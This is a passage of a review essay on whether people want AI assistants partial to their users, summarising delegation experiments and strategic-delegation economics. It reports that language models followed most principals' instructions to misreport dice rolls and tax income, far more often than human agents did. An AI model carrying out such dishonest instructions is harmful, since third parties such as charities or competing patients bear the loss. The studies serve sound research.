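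Academics show a similar pattern. In the survey reported in *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), researchers trusted themselves to use language models for limited, low-risk tasks but worried that colleagues would use them more extensively or improperly. The paper suggests that this could make researchers more receptive to strict guidelines, because they believe that they already regulate themselves and that others need oversight. Some public support for a rule on assistants might have the same source, and that support would be fragile because it depends on people believing that the rule will constrain only others.

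Low expectations of others can lead even unselfish people to put themselves first. In the car experiments by de Melo and colleagues, participants were more willing to risk their own safety for pedestrians if they believed most others had done so. Someone with that attitude who expects everybody else's assistant to be partial has a reason to get a partial one too, even though she would have preferred not to. Purcell and colleagues warned that such pessimism about other people's use could become self-fulfilling.

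### Language models that split money

Suppose Ana can divide £10 between herself and a stranger, and she lets a language model do it for her. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied how appropriate people find such decisions when a model makes them on someone's behalf and when the person makes them directly. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants.

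They used a method that Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013, which pays people for identifying a social norm. Each participant rates an action on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and can earn a bonus if her rating matches the most common one among participants in the same condition. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money still does best by reporting what she thinks most people will say. She therefore has little reason to make herself look generous, but her ratings also don't reveal what she would want from her own assistant.

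In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated eleven ways of splitting £10 in the dictator game, in which the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives. Participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate, whether a person or a model had made it. But whenever the recipient got £7 or less, participants rated the model's decision as less appropriate than the same decision by a person. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.21 when the recipient got £4 and 0.20 at £5.

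A model that splits the money equally favours neither side, so the penalty at £5 cannot be a reaction to selfishness. People seem to dislike the delegation itself. Selfishness probably matters too, because the penalty was larger on average for splits that favoured the divider than for those that favoured the recipient.

The second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to do so. They were thus willing to let a machine stand up for the person it represents, which fits the view that an assistant is like a lawyer. However, someone who rejects a low offer gives up their own share to enforce a norm of fairness, which is very different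 from taking a spare appointment.

Participants also found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a person. Strangely, this difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money, and participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than a low offer from a person. So here, too, people seem to object more to the offer coming from a machine than to its being low.

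Niszczota and Antoniou expect attitudes to language models to be the opposite of attitudes to driverless cars, which people would praise for being impartial but not buy. They suggest that people may criticise language models and know that overuse harms society, but still rely on them too much because delegating saves time and spares them awkward decisions.

This is a conjecture from the paper's introduction, and the experiments did not test it, since no participant had to say whether she would delegate. In both cases, people's private choices would differ from what they think is good for everyone, so the two are not opposites with respect to the dilemma.

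The paper also describes, in a simplified formula from earlier economic work, why people follow norms at all: breaking one has a psychological cost, which grows with the square of the deviation. Applied to the £10, a person who gives *g*, where *g* is less than the normal £5, has a utility of

(10 − *g*) − γ(5 − *g*)²

where γ is how much she minds breaking the norm. Her best choice is *g* = 5 − 1/(2γ). If γ is 0.25, she gives £3. If she minds only half as much when a model does the splitting, γ falls to 0.125 and she gives £1, although the norm is still £5. The first experiment established that the norm stays the same under delegation, but it did not measure γ. People may therefore agree that assistants should split things equally and still tell their own to do otherwise.

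### Judgments that depend on who benefits

People's idea of what is fair also shifts with their interests. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, ran three experiments with 1,880 Americans, who judged financial decisions made by an AI system or a person. Depending on the condition, the participant gained from the decision, lost from it or was unaffected. In the first two experiments, participants saw decision-makers as fairer and more moral when an unfair decision benefited the participants themselves than when it benefited someone else. In the third, participants preferred an unfair decision-maker who benefited them to a fair one whose decision left them worse off.

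The bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI system. Participants thought it had less of a mind and liked it less, and in the second and third experiments these differences partly explained the weaker bias.

This is a problem for any survey that asks people whether assistants should be fair. Ana could sincerely say yes and still think that an assistant that gets her the first appointment is being fair. Survey questions would have to specify who gets what without using the word "fair". The bias might also be stronger for a personal assistant than for the AI in these experiments. Eder and colleagues found that people see assistants that share their opinions as warmer and more trustworthy, so adapting an assistant to its user may restore some of the liking that Miazek and Bocian found lacking. Nobody seems to have tested this.

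People go easy on decisions that benefit them, but participants in Purcell and colleagues' Study 2 were stricter about their own use than about other people's. This may be because those participants were judging their own conduct, whereas here someone else made the decision and the participant only profited from it. A person with an assistant is somewhere in between, because she chooses the assistant but leaves the individual decisions to it. If delegating makes her feel that she is benefiting from a decision rather than making it, she may let the assistant favour her in ways she would be ashamed to favour herself.

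Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, studied a case in which people know in advance which side they are on. They asked 2,449 people in the US and the UK whether welfare claims should be decided by public servants or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. The government is the program's principal, and the claimants are third parties harmed by the program's mistakes.

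On average, Americans would accept a 2.4-point increase in wrongful rejections for each week saved, and the British would accept 5 points. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the US and 5.7 in the UK. This gap barely shows in a national average. The American sample had one claimant for every four non-claimants, so the gap lowers the overall figure by little more than a point.

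Participants also predicted the other group's answers. On average, British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though they earned a small payment for each guess within 5 points of the truth. Knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits in the past or expecting to claim soon made no clear difference.

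These errors are modest, but they matter for veil-of-ignorance questions, which assume that people can imagine the position of everyone the rule affects. A healthy person with flexible working hours may favour a rule for booking assistants that she believes is good for the seriously ill, but be wrong about what they want.

### What people ask for unprompted

The surveys described so far gave people options to rate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed free-text answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. Participants imagined instructing a language model how to behave and described, in two to five sentences, the principles it should always follow.

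Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. About 12% asked for fairness or equality, 5% for obedience, and only two people out of 1,500 for loyalty. These answers seem to show that hardly anyone wants an assistant that favors its user.

That conclusion would be hasty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that people writing whatever comes to mind may leave out things they take for granted, and chatbot users have little reason to suspect that the chatbot is working for someone else. Requests for fairness were mostly about discrimination against social groups and respect for different cultures, which have little to do with how an assistant should weigh its user's interests against a stranger's. The percentages are also approximate, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

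The question also does not make clear whose AI the participants had in mind. Some answers read like instructions for a personal assistant, such as a request for replies that match the writer's religious views. Others are about humanity as a whole. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that participants occasionally acknowledged that what users want can differ from the "greater good". They add that companies commonly train models on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and that these comparisons do not let people separate their personal preferences from their view of the public good.

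Many participants distinguished between what AI should do by default and on request. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another did not want the AI to sound human unless the user asked it to. Anyone can request such an exception, so it involves no double standard. Ana could sincerely support a rule that all assistants are impartial by default and partial on request.

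But this rule would not resolve her and Ben's dilemma, because each would still do better by asking for partiality. The default would help only if many people left it unchanged, or if asking for partiality had some disadvantage. Other participants wanted limits that no user could remove. One wrote that AI should "never recommend anything that is underhanded, unfair or illegal", which is closer to a mandate.

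### The missing survey

In a direct test, respondents would read about a task in which an assistant can help the person it works for only by making a third party worse off. Each respondent would then say how her own assistant, other people's assistants, and everyone's assistants under a single rule should handle it. None of these surveys did that. The surveys about driverless cars did something similar, but they offered a few fixed settings, whereas an assistant can favor the person it works for to any degree.

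A survey could measure how partial people want an assistant to be by asking how much longer they would let it make a stranger wait for each day it saves its user. Suppose Ana would accept at most two extra days of waiting for a stranger so that her assistant could get her seen one day sooner. She then gives the stranger's waiting time half the weight of her own. In the appointment example, a partial assistant stops being worth having at exactly that weight. Anyone who refused to impose even two days would have no reason to defect. Asking the same question about Ben's assistant, and then about a rule for everyone, would show how large each person's self-other gap is and whether it is large enough to create a dilemma.

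The surveys also don't cover principals that are organisations. A clinic, an insurer or an employer can have an assistant, and the manager who chooses it has a duty to the organisation, while Ana has no such duty to anyone. The manager might think that assistants in general should be impartial, want an impartial one at home, and still buy one for the office that favours the organisation.

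## Experiments with money at stake

People answering a survey can endorse an impartial rule without giving anything up. Experimenters can change that by paying participants according to what an AI does on their instructions. In some experiments participants choose a rule for a whole group's AI, and in others each participant instructs her own. No published experiment seems to have had the same people do both for money, so the evidence about the two halves of the self-other gap comes from different people.

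### One rule for a whole group

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four and was told that her bonus would grow with every tree collected in her own field. Some fields were dense and others sparse. An AI assistant would collect extra trees, and the participant alone chose the principle it would follow. The other three players were computer programs, although participants in four of the studies were told they were people.

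One principle was to collect as many trees as possible, which sent the assistant to the dense fields. The other was to collect trees for the players who had started out worst off. Some participants chose a principle behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards. A participant who knows that she has a dense field can favour herself by choosing the first principle, even though both principles look impartial because neither names anyone.

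Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. A chart in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*, shows almost three quarters doing so, compared with well under half of those who knew their field. People who knew their field tended to pick whichever principle paid them more. Weidinger and colleagues compared the groups by their odds, the number who chose to help the worst-off divided by the number who did not. After allowing for people's fields, they found that the odds were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest studies, which give more precise estimates.

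The difference measures self-interest because chance alone decided who was behind the veil. Both groups played the same game for the same money and chose between the same principles, but only the group not behind the veil knew which principle would pay them more. Someone who cared only about fairness would choose the same principle with or without that knowledge.

Under the rules as participants understood them, most of those behind the veil chose a principle that gave them a smaller expected bonus, although the researchers eventually paid everyone the maximum. Each participant was equally likely to get any of the four fields, so the maximising principle, which produced the largest group harvest, also gave each person the highest expected bonus. Fear of getting the worst field could explain why most people didn't choose it, but their attitudes to risk predicted their choices only weakly.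 Whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice was a much better predictor, though people who explain a choice afterwards may be rationalising it.

Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often, so the veil probably changed what they thought about as well as what they knew, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. The wording of the principles also mattered. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts to show who would get what, they found no reliable effect of the veil.

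Research on medical care supports the self-interest explanation. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021) found that people were more willing to save younger patients when care was scarce if they reasoned as though they didn't know which patient they would be. Older participants, who had the most to lose, had opposed favouring the young, and the exercise reversed their view.

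After the harvest, participants in the tree game got new fields and said which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Weidinger and colleagues looked at those who had chosen to help the worst-off, had benefited from it, and now had a dense field. In the second study, 66% of these participants who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

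That comparison makes the veil look more effective than it is. Many people who knew they had a sparse field had presumably chosen to help the worst-off because it benefited them, and they dropped the principle when it no longer did. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen it for that reason. The other 34% of the veil group matter more for the dilemma, because they gave up the principle once they knew it would work against them, even though keeping it in a hypothetical round would have cost them nothing.

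These studies show that people will choose a rule that helps others when they don't know their own position, and that many choose differently once they know it. In these studies, though, a single AI served the whole group. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that later research look at cases where one of the parties owns the AI.

### Telling one's own agent what to do

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people their own agents. In a standard test of honesty, participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one US cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

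| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The last figure looks worse than it is because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would be counted as honest about 14% of the time. However, Köbis and colleagues also analysed how far the reports exceeded the true rolls, and their main findings held.

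They explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable people find it to give each kind of instruction. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) used the same dial with 788 people to test whether people cheat because they can't tell exactly what the program will do. They showed some participants a table of what the program would report at each setting. The table made no clear difference. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (maximum cheating), the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it.

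Participants asked for less cheating when the ends of the dial were relabeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56, and the most common choice changed from maximum cheating (31% of participants) to full honesty (30%). Apparently people knew what they were asking for but preferred not to call it cheating. An assistant with a setting called "put me first" might therefore attract more users than one with a setting called "put others last", even if the two settings did the same thing.

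In Köbis and colleagues' second study, participants could choose whether to delegate at all. The researchers expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions, since these made it easier to cheat with a clear conscience. But about half delegated whichever interface they had. People seem to take advantage of a vague interface when they have one, but not to seek one out.

Principals behaved differently in a supplementary study, where they could choose among agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to buying an assistant that favors its user, and it supports the claim that people want one.

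In the third study, 390 principals each wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model in ordinary language, as people do with assistants. The principals reported that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for models.

The agents' responses differed far more. When principals asked for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across this study and the next, although refusing cost them money. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the result shows how assistants could make a society more partial without any change in what people want. A secretary might refuse to exaggerate Ana's symptoms to the clinic, which protects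 Ben, and he loses that protection if an AI assistant complies instead.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from misreporting die rolls. Adding a line to the end of the principal's message that explicitly forbade it worked best. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective, except with GPT-4, the oldest of the four models.

Cheating in the dice game cost only the researchers money. In the fourth study, it took money from a charity people cared about, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed the charity a 35% tax on this income, which their agents then reported. On average, participants wanted the models to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

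Both figures are high, which matters more here than the small gap between them. Each cent of tax a participant avoided was a cent the Red Cross lost, so even someone who cared about the Red Cross's money 90% as much as her own would have done best by declaring nothing. Since the average was above 80%, most participants can't simply have been weighing their own gain against the charity's loss. They probably thought people should report their income honestly and wanted their agents to do so too.

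Cheating is also only a rough stand-in for partiality. An assistant can be partial without lying, for example by holding a spare appointment for Ana, and people who would never ask for a false report might accept that. The dice and tax games may therefore understate how many people want a partial assistant.

### Observers who pay to object

In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) combined the dice game with potential losses for a charity. Their 600 principals told either a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit before accuracy. Principals made more unethical requests of AI agents than of human agents, and the charity lost more when principals delegated to AI.

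In a second study, 300 observers saw principals' instructions and could pay to flag one. Flagging cancelled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical requests, whether they were addressed to a human or an AI. Because the requests to AI agents were more unethical, observers flagged them more often, which fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI.

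The observers' payments are the best evidence so far of what people want from other people's agents, because someone who gives up her own money to undo a stranger's selfish instruction really does object to it. The principals' requests show what people want from their own agents. Together, the two studies' results look like a self-other gap, but the observers did not instruct agents for profit themselves, so nobody knows how many of those who flagged others would have made the same request.

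The remedy also depends on seeing the instruction. The clinic's receptionist sees a request for an appointment but doesn't know what Ana told her assistant.

### Sellers who choose an objective for their AI

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied markets in which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not, as with car repairs or medical treatment. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. Solving it was worth 10 to her, and walking away was worth 1.6. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Without consumer protection, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

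Sellers could let a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set their prices and choose the treatments. In one version of the experiment, they could also choose the model's objective. A self-interested model maximised the seller's payoff, which makes it an extreme kind of partial assistant. An efficiency-minded model maximised the seller's and buyer's combined payoff, so it was an impartial assistant in the sense used here. Sellers could also choose a model whose only objective was fairness between the two, or one with no stated objective.

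In the unprotected market, the self-interested model charged 5 and always gave the cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2, so the seller made 3 on each buyer. The treatment worked half the time and was worth 10 to the buyer when it did, so the buyer could expect 10/2 − 5 = 0. The efficiency-minded model charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. If it treated and charged honestly, the seller made 2 on either treatment, and the buyer gained 6 from the cheap one or 2 from the expensive one, an average of 4. A seller who chose the efficiency-minded model therefore made 1 less per buyer, and the buyer could expect 4 more.

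Most sellers delegated, and more did when they could choose the objective. The self-interested and efficiency-minded models were the most popular, and 20% of sellers who delegated chose the fairness model. A small majority thus chose an objective that took the buyer's payoff into account. Erlei had not told them that buyers might see the objective, so they were not trying to attract customers. This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that people want their own agents to favor them, although a large minority did want that.

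A model's efficiency-minded objective made little difference when buyers couldn't see it. In the unprotected market with hidden objectives, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested model and only 20% an efficiency-minded one, probably because the self-interested model charged less. When buyers could see the objectives, 11% chose the self-interested model and 58% the efficiency-minded one, and the market's total income rose from 52% of the maximum to 74%. The table shows average earnings in the unprotected market.

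| Models on offer | Objective | Earnings per buyer | Earnings per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses the objective | Disclosed | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Seller chooses the objective | Hidden | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-interested only | Disclosed | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Self-interested only | Hidden | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When the models' objectives were hidden, a market in which most sellers who delegated chose considerate models was no more efficient than one that offered only self-interested models. This suggests that people may not solve the problem by choosing considerate assistants, because sellers who use self-interested ones can take their business.

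But sellers earned most in the last row, where every model was self-interested and nobody could tell, and buyers bore the loss, so the table doesn't show a social dilemma among sellers. The dilemma appears only for people who sometimes buy and sometimes sell. Someone who did both equally often would average 2.2 in the first row and 1.55 in the last, so she would vote for disclosed objectives even though hidden self-interest paid her better as a seller.

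Disclosure's success in this experiment depended on buyers being able to trust what they saw and to go elsewhere. They could trust it because Erlei passed on the objective the seller had actually chosen. Ben cannot choose whom he competes with for an appointment that week, so learning that Ana's assistant is partial would not help him avoid it. It might help the clinic, which could refuse to deal with such assistants.

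### Fairer than self-interest predicts

In two other experiments, people seem to choose fairness when they shape an AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game, responding to offers from another player or an AI on how to split $10. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than participants who heard nothing about training.

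Participants in the first experiment might have turned down unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. So in a second experiment, one group trained an AI that only other people would face. This group turned down unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both did so more often than the control group. People apparently wanted the same thing from an AI whether they or strangers would deal with it.

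However, this generosity cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore cost them at most 15 cents if that round was chosen, which had a 1 in 24 chance, and less than one cent on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. Unlike the control group, participants in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam on every round. The picture was there to remind them about the training, but it may have made them feel watched.

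The participant was also training an opponent rather than her own agent, since the AI would later make offers to her or to other people. Ana might well want every assistant she deals with to make fair offers and still want her own to bargain hard. The experiment supports the claim that people endorse fair AI in general, but it doesn't show what they want from their own.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave people agents of their own. Six players started with 40 units each and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they all lost everything.

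When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose one of five ready-made agents to play for her, 13 of 15 groups did, and when players programmed their own agents, 7 of 8 did. Only 8.3% of the players who programmed an agent made one that never contributed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that using an agent commits a player to a plan and keeps her from reacting angrily when others contribute too little.

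With so few groups, the improvement could be luck. Two or three more successes among the human groups would have erased it. Payoffs also varied more between players who used agents, so some of them paid for others. Of the agents that players made themselves, 41% contributed when the others had fallen short. This was the most common type, and the researchers regard its strategy as mostly selfish because it lets others go first. About 10% reciprocated, contributing when the others had done so.

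The game also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. Suppose a player expects the other five to pay in 20 units each, or 100 in total. If she pays 20 as well, the group reaches 120 and she keeps 20. If she pays nothing, the group misses the target and she has only a 10% chance of keeping her 40, which is worth 4 on average. The game is therefore not a social dilemma in the strict sense, because a player does better by paying her share when the others pay theirs. So the agents' success doesn't show that people would give up an advantage to help strangers.

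### How the designs differ

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The experiments have conflicting results partly because they put people in very different situations.

| Experiment | Who could see what the principal chose | How the principal instructed the AI | Who lost from a selfish choice |
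|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues, dice | Only the researchers | Rules, examples, a dial or ordinary language | The research budget |
| Köbis and colleagues, tax | Only the researchers | Ordinary language | A charity |
| Purcell, Köbis and colleagues | Observers who could cancel the gain | By saying how far to put profit before accuracy | A charity |
| Erlei | Buyers, in some of the markets | By choosing an objective | Buyers |
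| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | The group saw what each agent paid | By choosing or writing a complete plan | The whole group, including the principal |

Directness has the best evidence because Köbis and Engelmann and their colleagues randomly varied the interface or its labels within a single game. People asked for less cheating when they had to spell it out or when the labels on the dial named it explicitly. Ana instructs her assistant in ordinary language, which in the dice game produced about as much cheating as written rules. But ordinary language can be as vague as a dial. If she says "Get me the earliest appointment you can," she hasn't asked for a lie, but she has left the assistant to decide whether to exaggerate her symptoms.

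Visibility seems to matter mainly when people who can see a choice can also respond to it. The observers could cancel a gain, and Erlei's buyers could go elsewhere. Secrecy alone isn't always harmful. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), players could secretly hand their decisions to a language model and did so about 41% of the time. Average payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. Players there hid their use of a machine, whereas in Erlei's markets the hidden fact was whose interests the machine served.

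It is harder to judge whether it matters who bears the harm, because none of these experiments changed only the victim. Some people cheated even when a charity bore the harm. The most cooperative agents came from the one game in which a selfish principal was likely to lose her own money too, so that game may be a poor model for the clinic, where Ana loses nothing if her assistant takes a slot that Ben needed more.

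Many participants preferred not to delegate. After trying both, 74% of principals in Köbis and colleagues' dice and tax games said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and most players in the collective-risk game said the same. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiations among several parties, 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that acted for them, although the AI acting for them produced the largest gains. People who make the decision themselves also still feel the embarrassment that restrains them. But these games paid small sums and took only a few minutes, so delegating saved very little time. Ana may be more willing to delegate if it spares her half an hour on hold with the clinic.

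## Economic models of everyone choosing their own agent's goals

Most of the experiments ended once participants had instructed their agents, so they didn't show how other people would then adjust their own agents, or where that process would stop. Economists study these questions with models, in which they assume what each person wants and work out what everyone will do.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a two-stage "preference selection game" in which people choose their AI agents' goals and the agents then bargain with each other over something valuable. Hadfield and Koh do not solve the game, but they warn that it could become a race to the bottom that destroys the value at stake.

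### Sending a tougher bargainer

Strategic delegation in bargaining is a much older idea than AI. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) analysed the tactics people use in wage talks, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements. Hadfield and Koh credit the idea of strategic delegation to his 1960 book, which includes the essay. They say that in later work, the principal often does best with an agent who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is.

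Suppose Ana is selling a bicycle that is worth £100 more to Ben than to her, so a sale creates a gain of £100 for them to divide. Two flexible agents would split it equally. But if Ana's agent refuses any deal that gives her less than £80, and Ben knows that nobody can change that minimum, he is better off accepting £20 than walking away. If both agents insist on £80, there is no sale.

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent is tough |
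|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is flexible | Ana £50, Ben £50 | Ana £20, Ben £80 |
| Ana's agent is tough | Ana £80, Ben £20 | Ana £0, Ben £0 |

This isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense because, unlike in the appointment example, Ana's best choice depends on Ben's. She wants a tough agent only if his is flexible. If she can commit to a tough agent first and let Ben see it, he gives in and the sale goes ahead on her terms. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, and the sale is lost only if both do commit.

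The loss comes when Ana and Ben choose at the same time. Suppose each sends a tough agent with probability *p*. A tough agent earns its principal 80(1 − *p*) on average, and a flexible one earns 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6. Neither Ana nor Ben can then gain by changing their own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Both agents are tough in 36% of worthwhile sales, and those sales fail. Each person can expect £32 instead of the £50 they would get if both agents were flexible.

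Real bargainers can usually back down, though they may face a penalty for it. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models a contest in which both sides try to commit and conceding carries a penalty. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but there are also equilibria in which agreement is delayed. How much tough agents waste therefore depends on how easily they can back down and whether their principals expect to renegotiate.

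Hadfield and Koh think AI makes the game more important because, in practice, a principal can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's. Ana may not find a broker who truly doesn't care whether the bicycle sells. She could tell an AI agent not to care, although it might not behave as she intended. Hadfield and Koh also point out that instructions are always incomplete and that researchers have questioned whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer.

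### Two sellers with aggressive agents

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied strategic delegation to companies whose owners hire managers to compete on their behalf. They found that when companies compete on quantity, owners pay managers more for an extra unit of output than the unit adds to profit. The managers therefore produce more than they would if they cared only about profit.

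Take two sellers of the same product. The price is *a* minus their total output, each unit costs *c* to make, and *a* − *c* = 30. If they sell *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, each unit earns a margin of 30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, so seller 1's profit is

(30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁

For a given *q*₂, seller 1's profit is highest when 30 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ = 0, so seller 1 should sell *q*₁ = (30 − *q*₂)/2. By the same reasoning, seller 2 should sell (30 − *q*₁)/2. Both equations hold only when each sells 10. The margin is then 10, and each earns 100.

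Now suppose seller 1 hands the decision to an agent that values every unit sold at *b* more than the profit it brings. The agent maximises (30 + *b* − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁ and therefore sells (30 + *b* − *q*₂)/2. Seller 2 sees this and still sells (30 − *q*₁)/2. Solving the two equations gives

*q*₁ = 10 + 2*b*/3 and *q*₂ = 10 − *b*/3

The aggressive agent sells more, and seller 2 cuts back because extra output would push the price down further. The margin is now 10 − *b*/3, so seller 1's actual profit is

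(10 − *b*/3)(10 + 2*b*/3) = 100 + 10*b*/3 − 2*b*²/9

This is highest when *b* = 7.5. Seller 1 then sells 15 units and seller 2 sells 7.5, both at a margin of 7.5, so they earn 112.5 and 56.25.

Seller 2 can do the same. If the agents' bonuses are *b*₁ and *b*₂, seller 1's output is 10 + (2*b*₁ − *b*₂)/3 and the margin is 10 − (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/3. Seller 1's profit is output times margin, which is highest when 4*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 30. Seller 2's condition is the same with the bonuses swapped, so both choose a bonus of 6. Each sells 12 units at a margin of 6 and earns 72.

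This is a social dilemma for the sellers. Suppose each can choose only between an ordinary agent and an aggressive one with a bonus of 6. The aggressive agent earns its seller 112 instead of 100 against an ordinary agent, and 72 instead of 64 against another aggressive one. Each seller does better with the aggressive agent whatever the other chooses, but when both choose it, each earns 72 instead of the 100 they would have earned with ordinary agents.

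But the buyers are better off. Their gain is the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, which here is half the square of total output. The table compares the results when the agents have different goals.

| What the agents maximise | Units sold | Sellers earn | Buyers gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each its own seller's profit | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 | 200 | 400 |
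| Profit plus a bonus, for seller 1 only | 15 and 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 | 253.1 | 421.9 |
| Profit plus a bonus, for both | 12 and 12 | 72 and 72 | 288 | 432 |
| The two sellers' combined profit | 7.5 and 7.5 | 112.5 and 112.5 | 112.5 | 337.5 |
| Everyone's gains, including the buyers' | 15 and 15 | 0 and 0 | 450 | 450 |

When both sellers use aggressive agents, the sellers lose a total of 56 and the buyers gain 88. So a contest that hurts all the competing principals can help third parties, and a rule that ended it to protect those principals would leave the public worse off.

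In the last two rows, the outcome depends on whose interests an impartial agent counts. Agents that treated the two sellers equally but ignored the buyers would behave like a cartel, which is the worst result for buyers in the table. Agents that gave everyone equal weight would sell until the price fell to cost. Total gains would be as high as possible, but the sellers would make no profit. The sellers would prefer even the contest between aggressive agents, so universal impartiality would not be better for everyone here than universal partiality.

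### When the advantage disappears

An aggressive agent helps its seller only if the other seller can see its goal. Suppose seller 2 can't see it and expects seller 1 to sell 10 units. Seller 2 then sells 10 whatever goal seller 1 chose. If seller 1's agent had a bonus of 6, it would sell 13, the margin would fall to 7, and seller 1 would earn 91 instead of 100. If goals are secret, both sellers do best with ordinary agents, and each sells 10 units again.

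The goal must also be hard to change. If both sellers have agents with a bonus of 6, seller 2's agent sells 12 units. Seller 1 would earn the most by selling 9, making 81 instead of 72, so it has a reason to override its own agent at the last moment. If seller 2 knows that seller 1 can do this, seller 1's aggressive agent is no longer a credible threat, and both sellers go back to selling 10 units each.

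For AI, this works against Hadfield and Koh's point about flexibility. An owner who can give an agent any goal in a few seconds can usually replace it just as quickly. Hadfield and Koh note that companies can adjust commercial models and that anyone can download and modify openly published ones. A goal typed into a settings page is therefore a weak commitment. Ana's commitment may be stronger if a developer has trained her assistant to bargain hard and she can't soften it. Hadfield and Koh also discuss agents that can read each other's code, which could make goals easier to verify.

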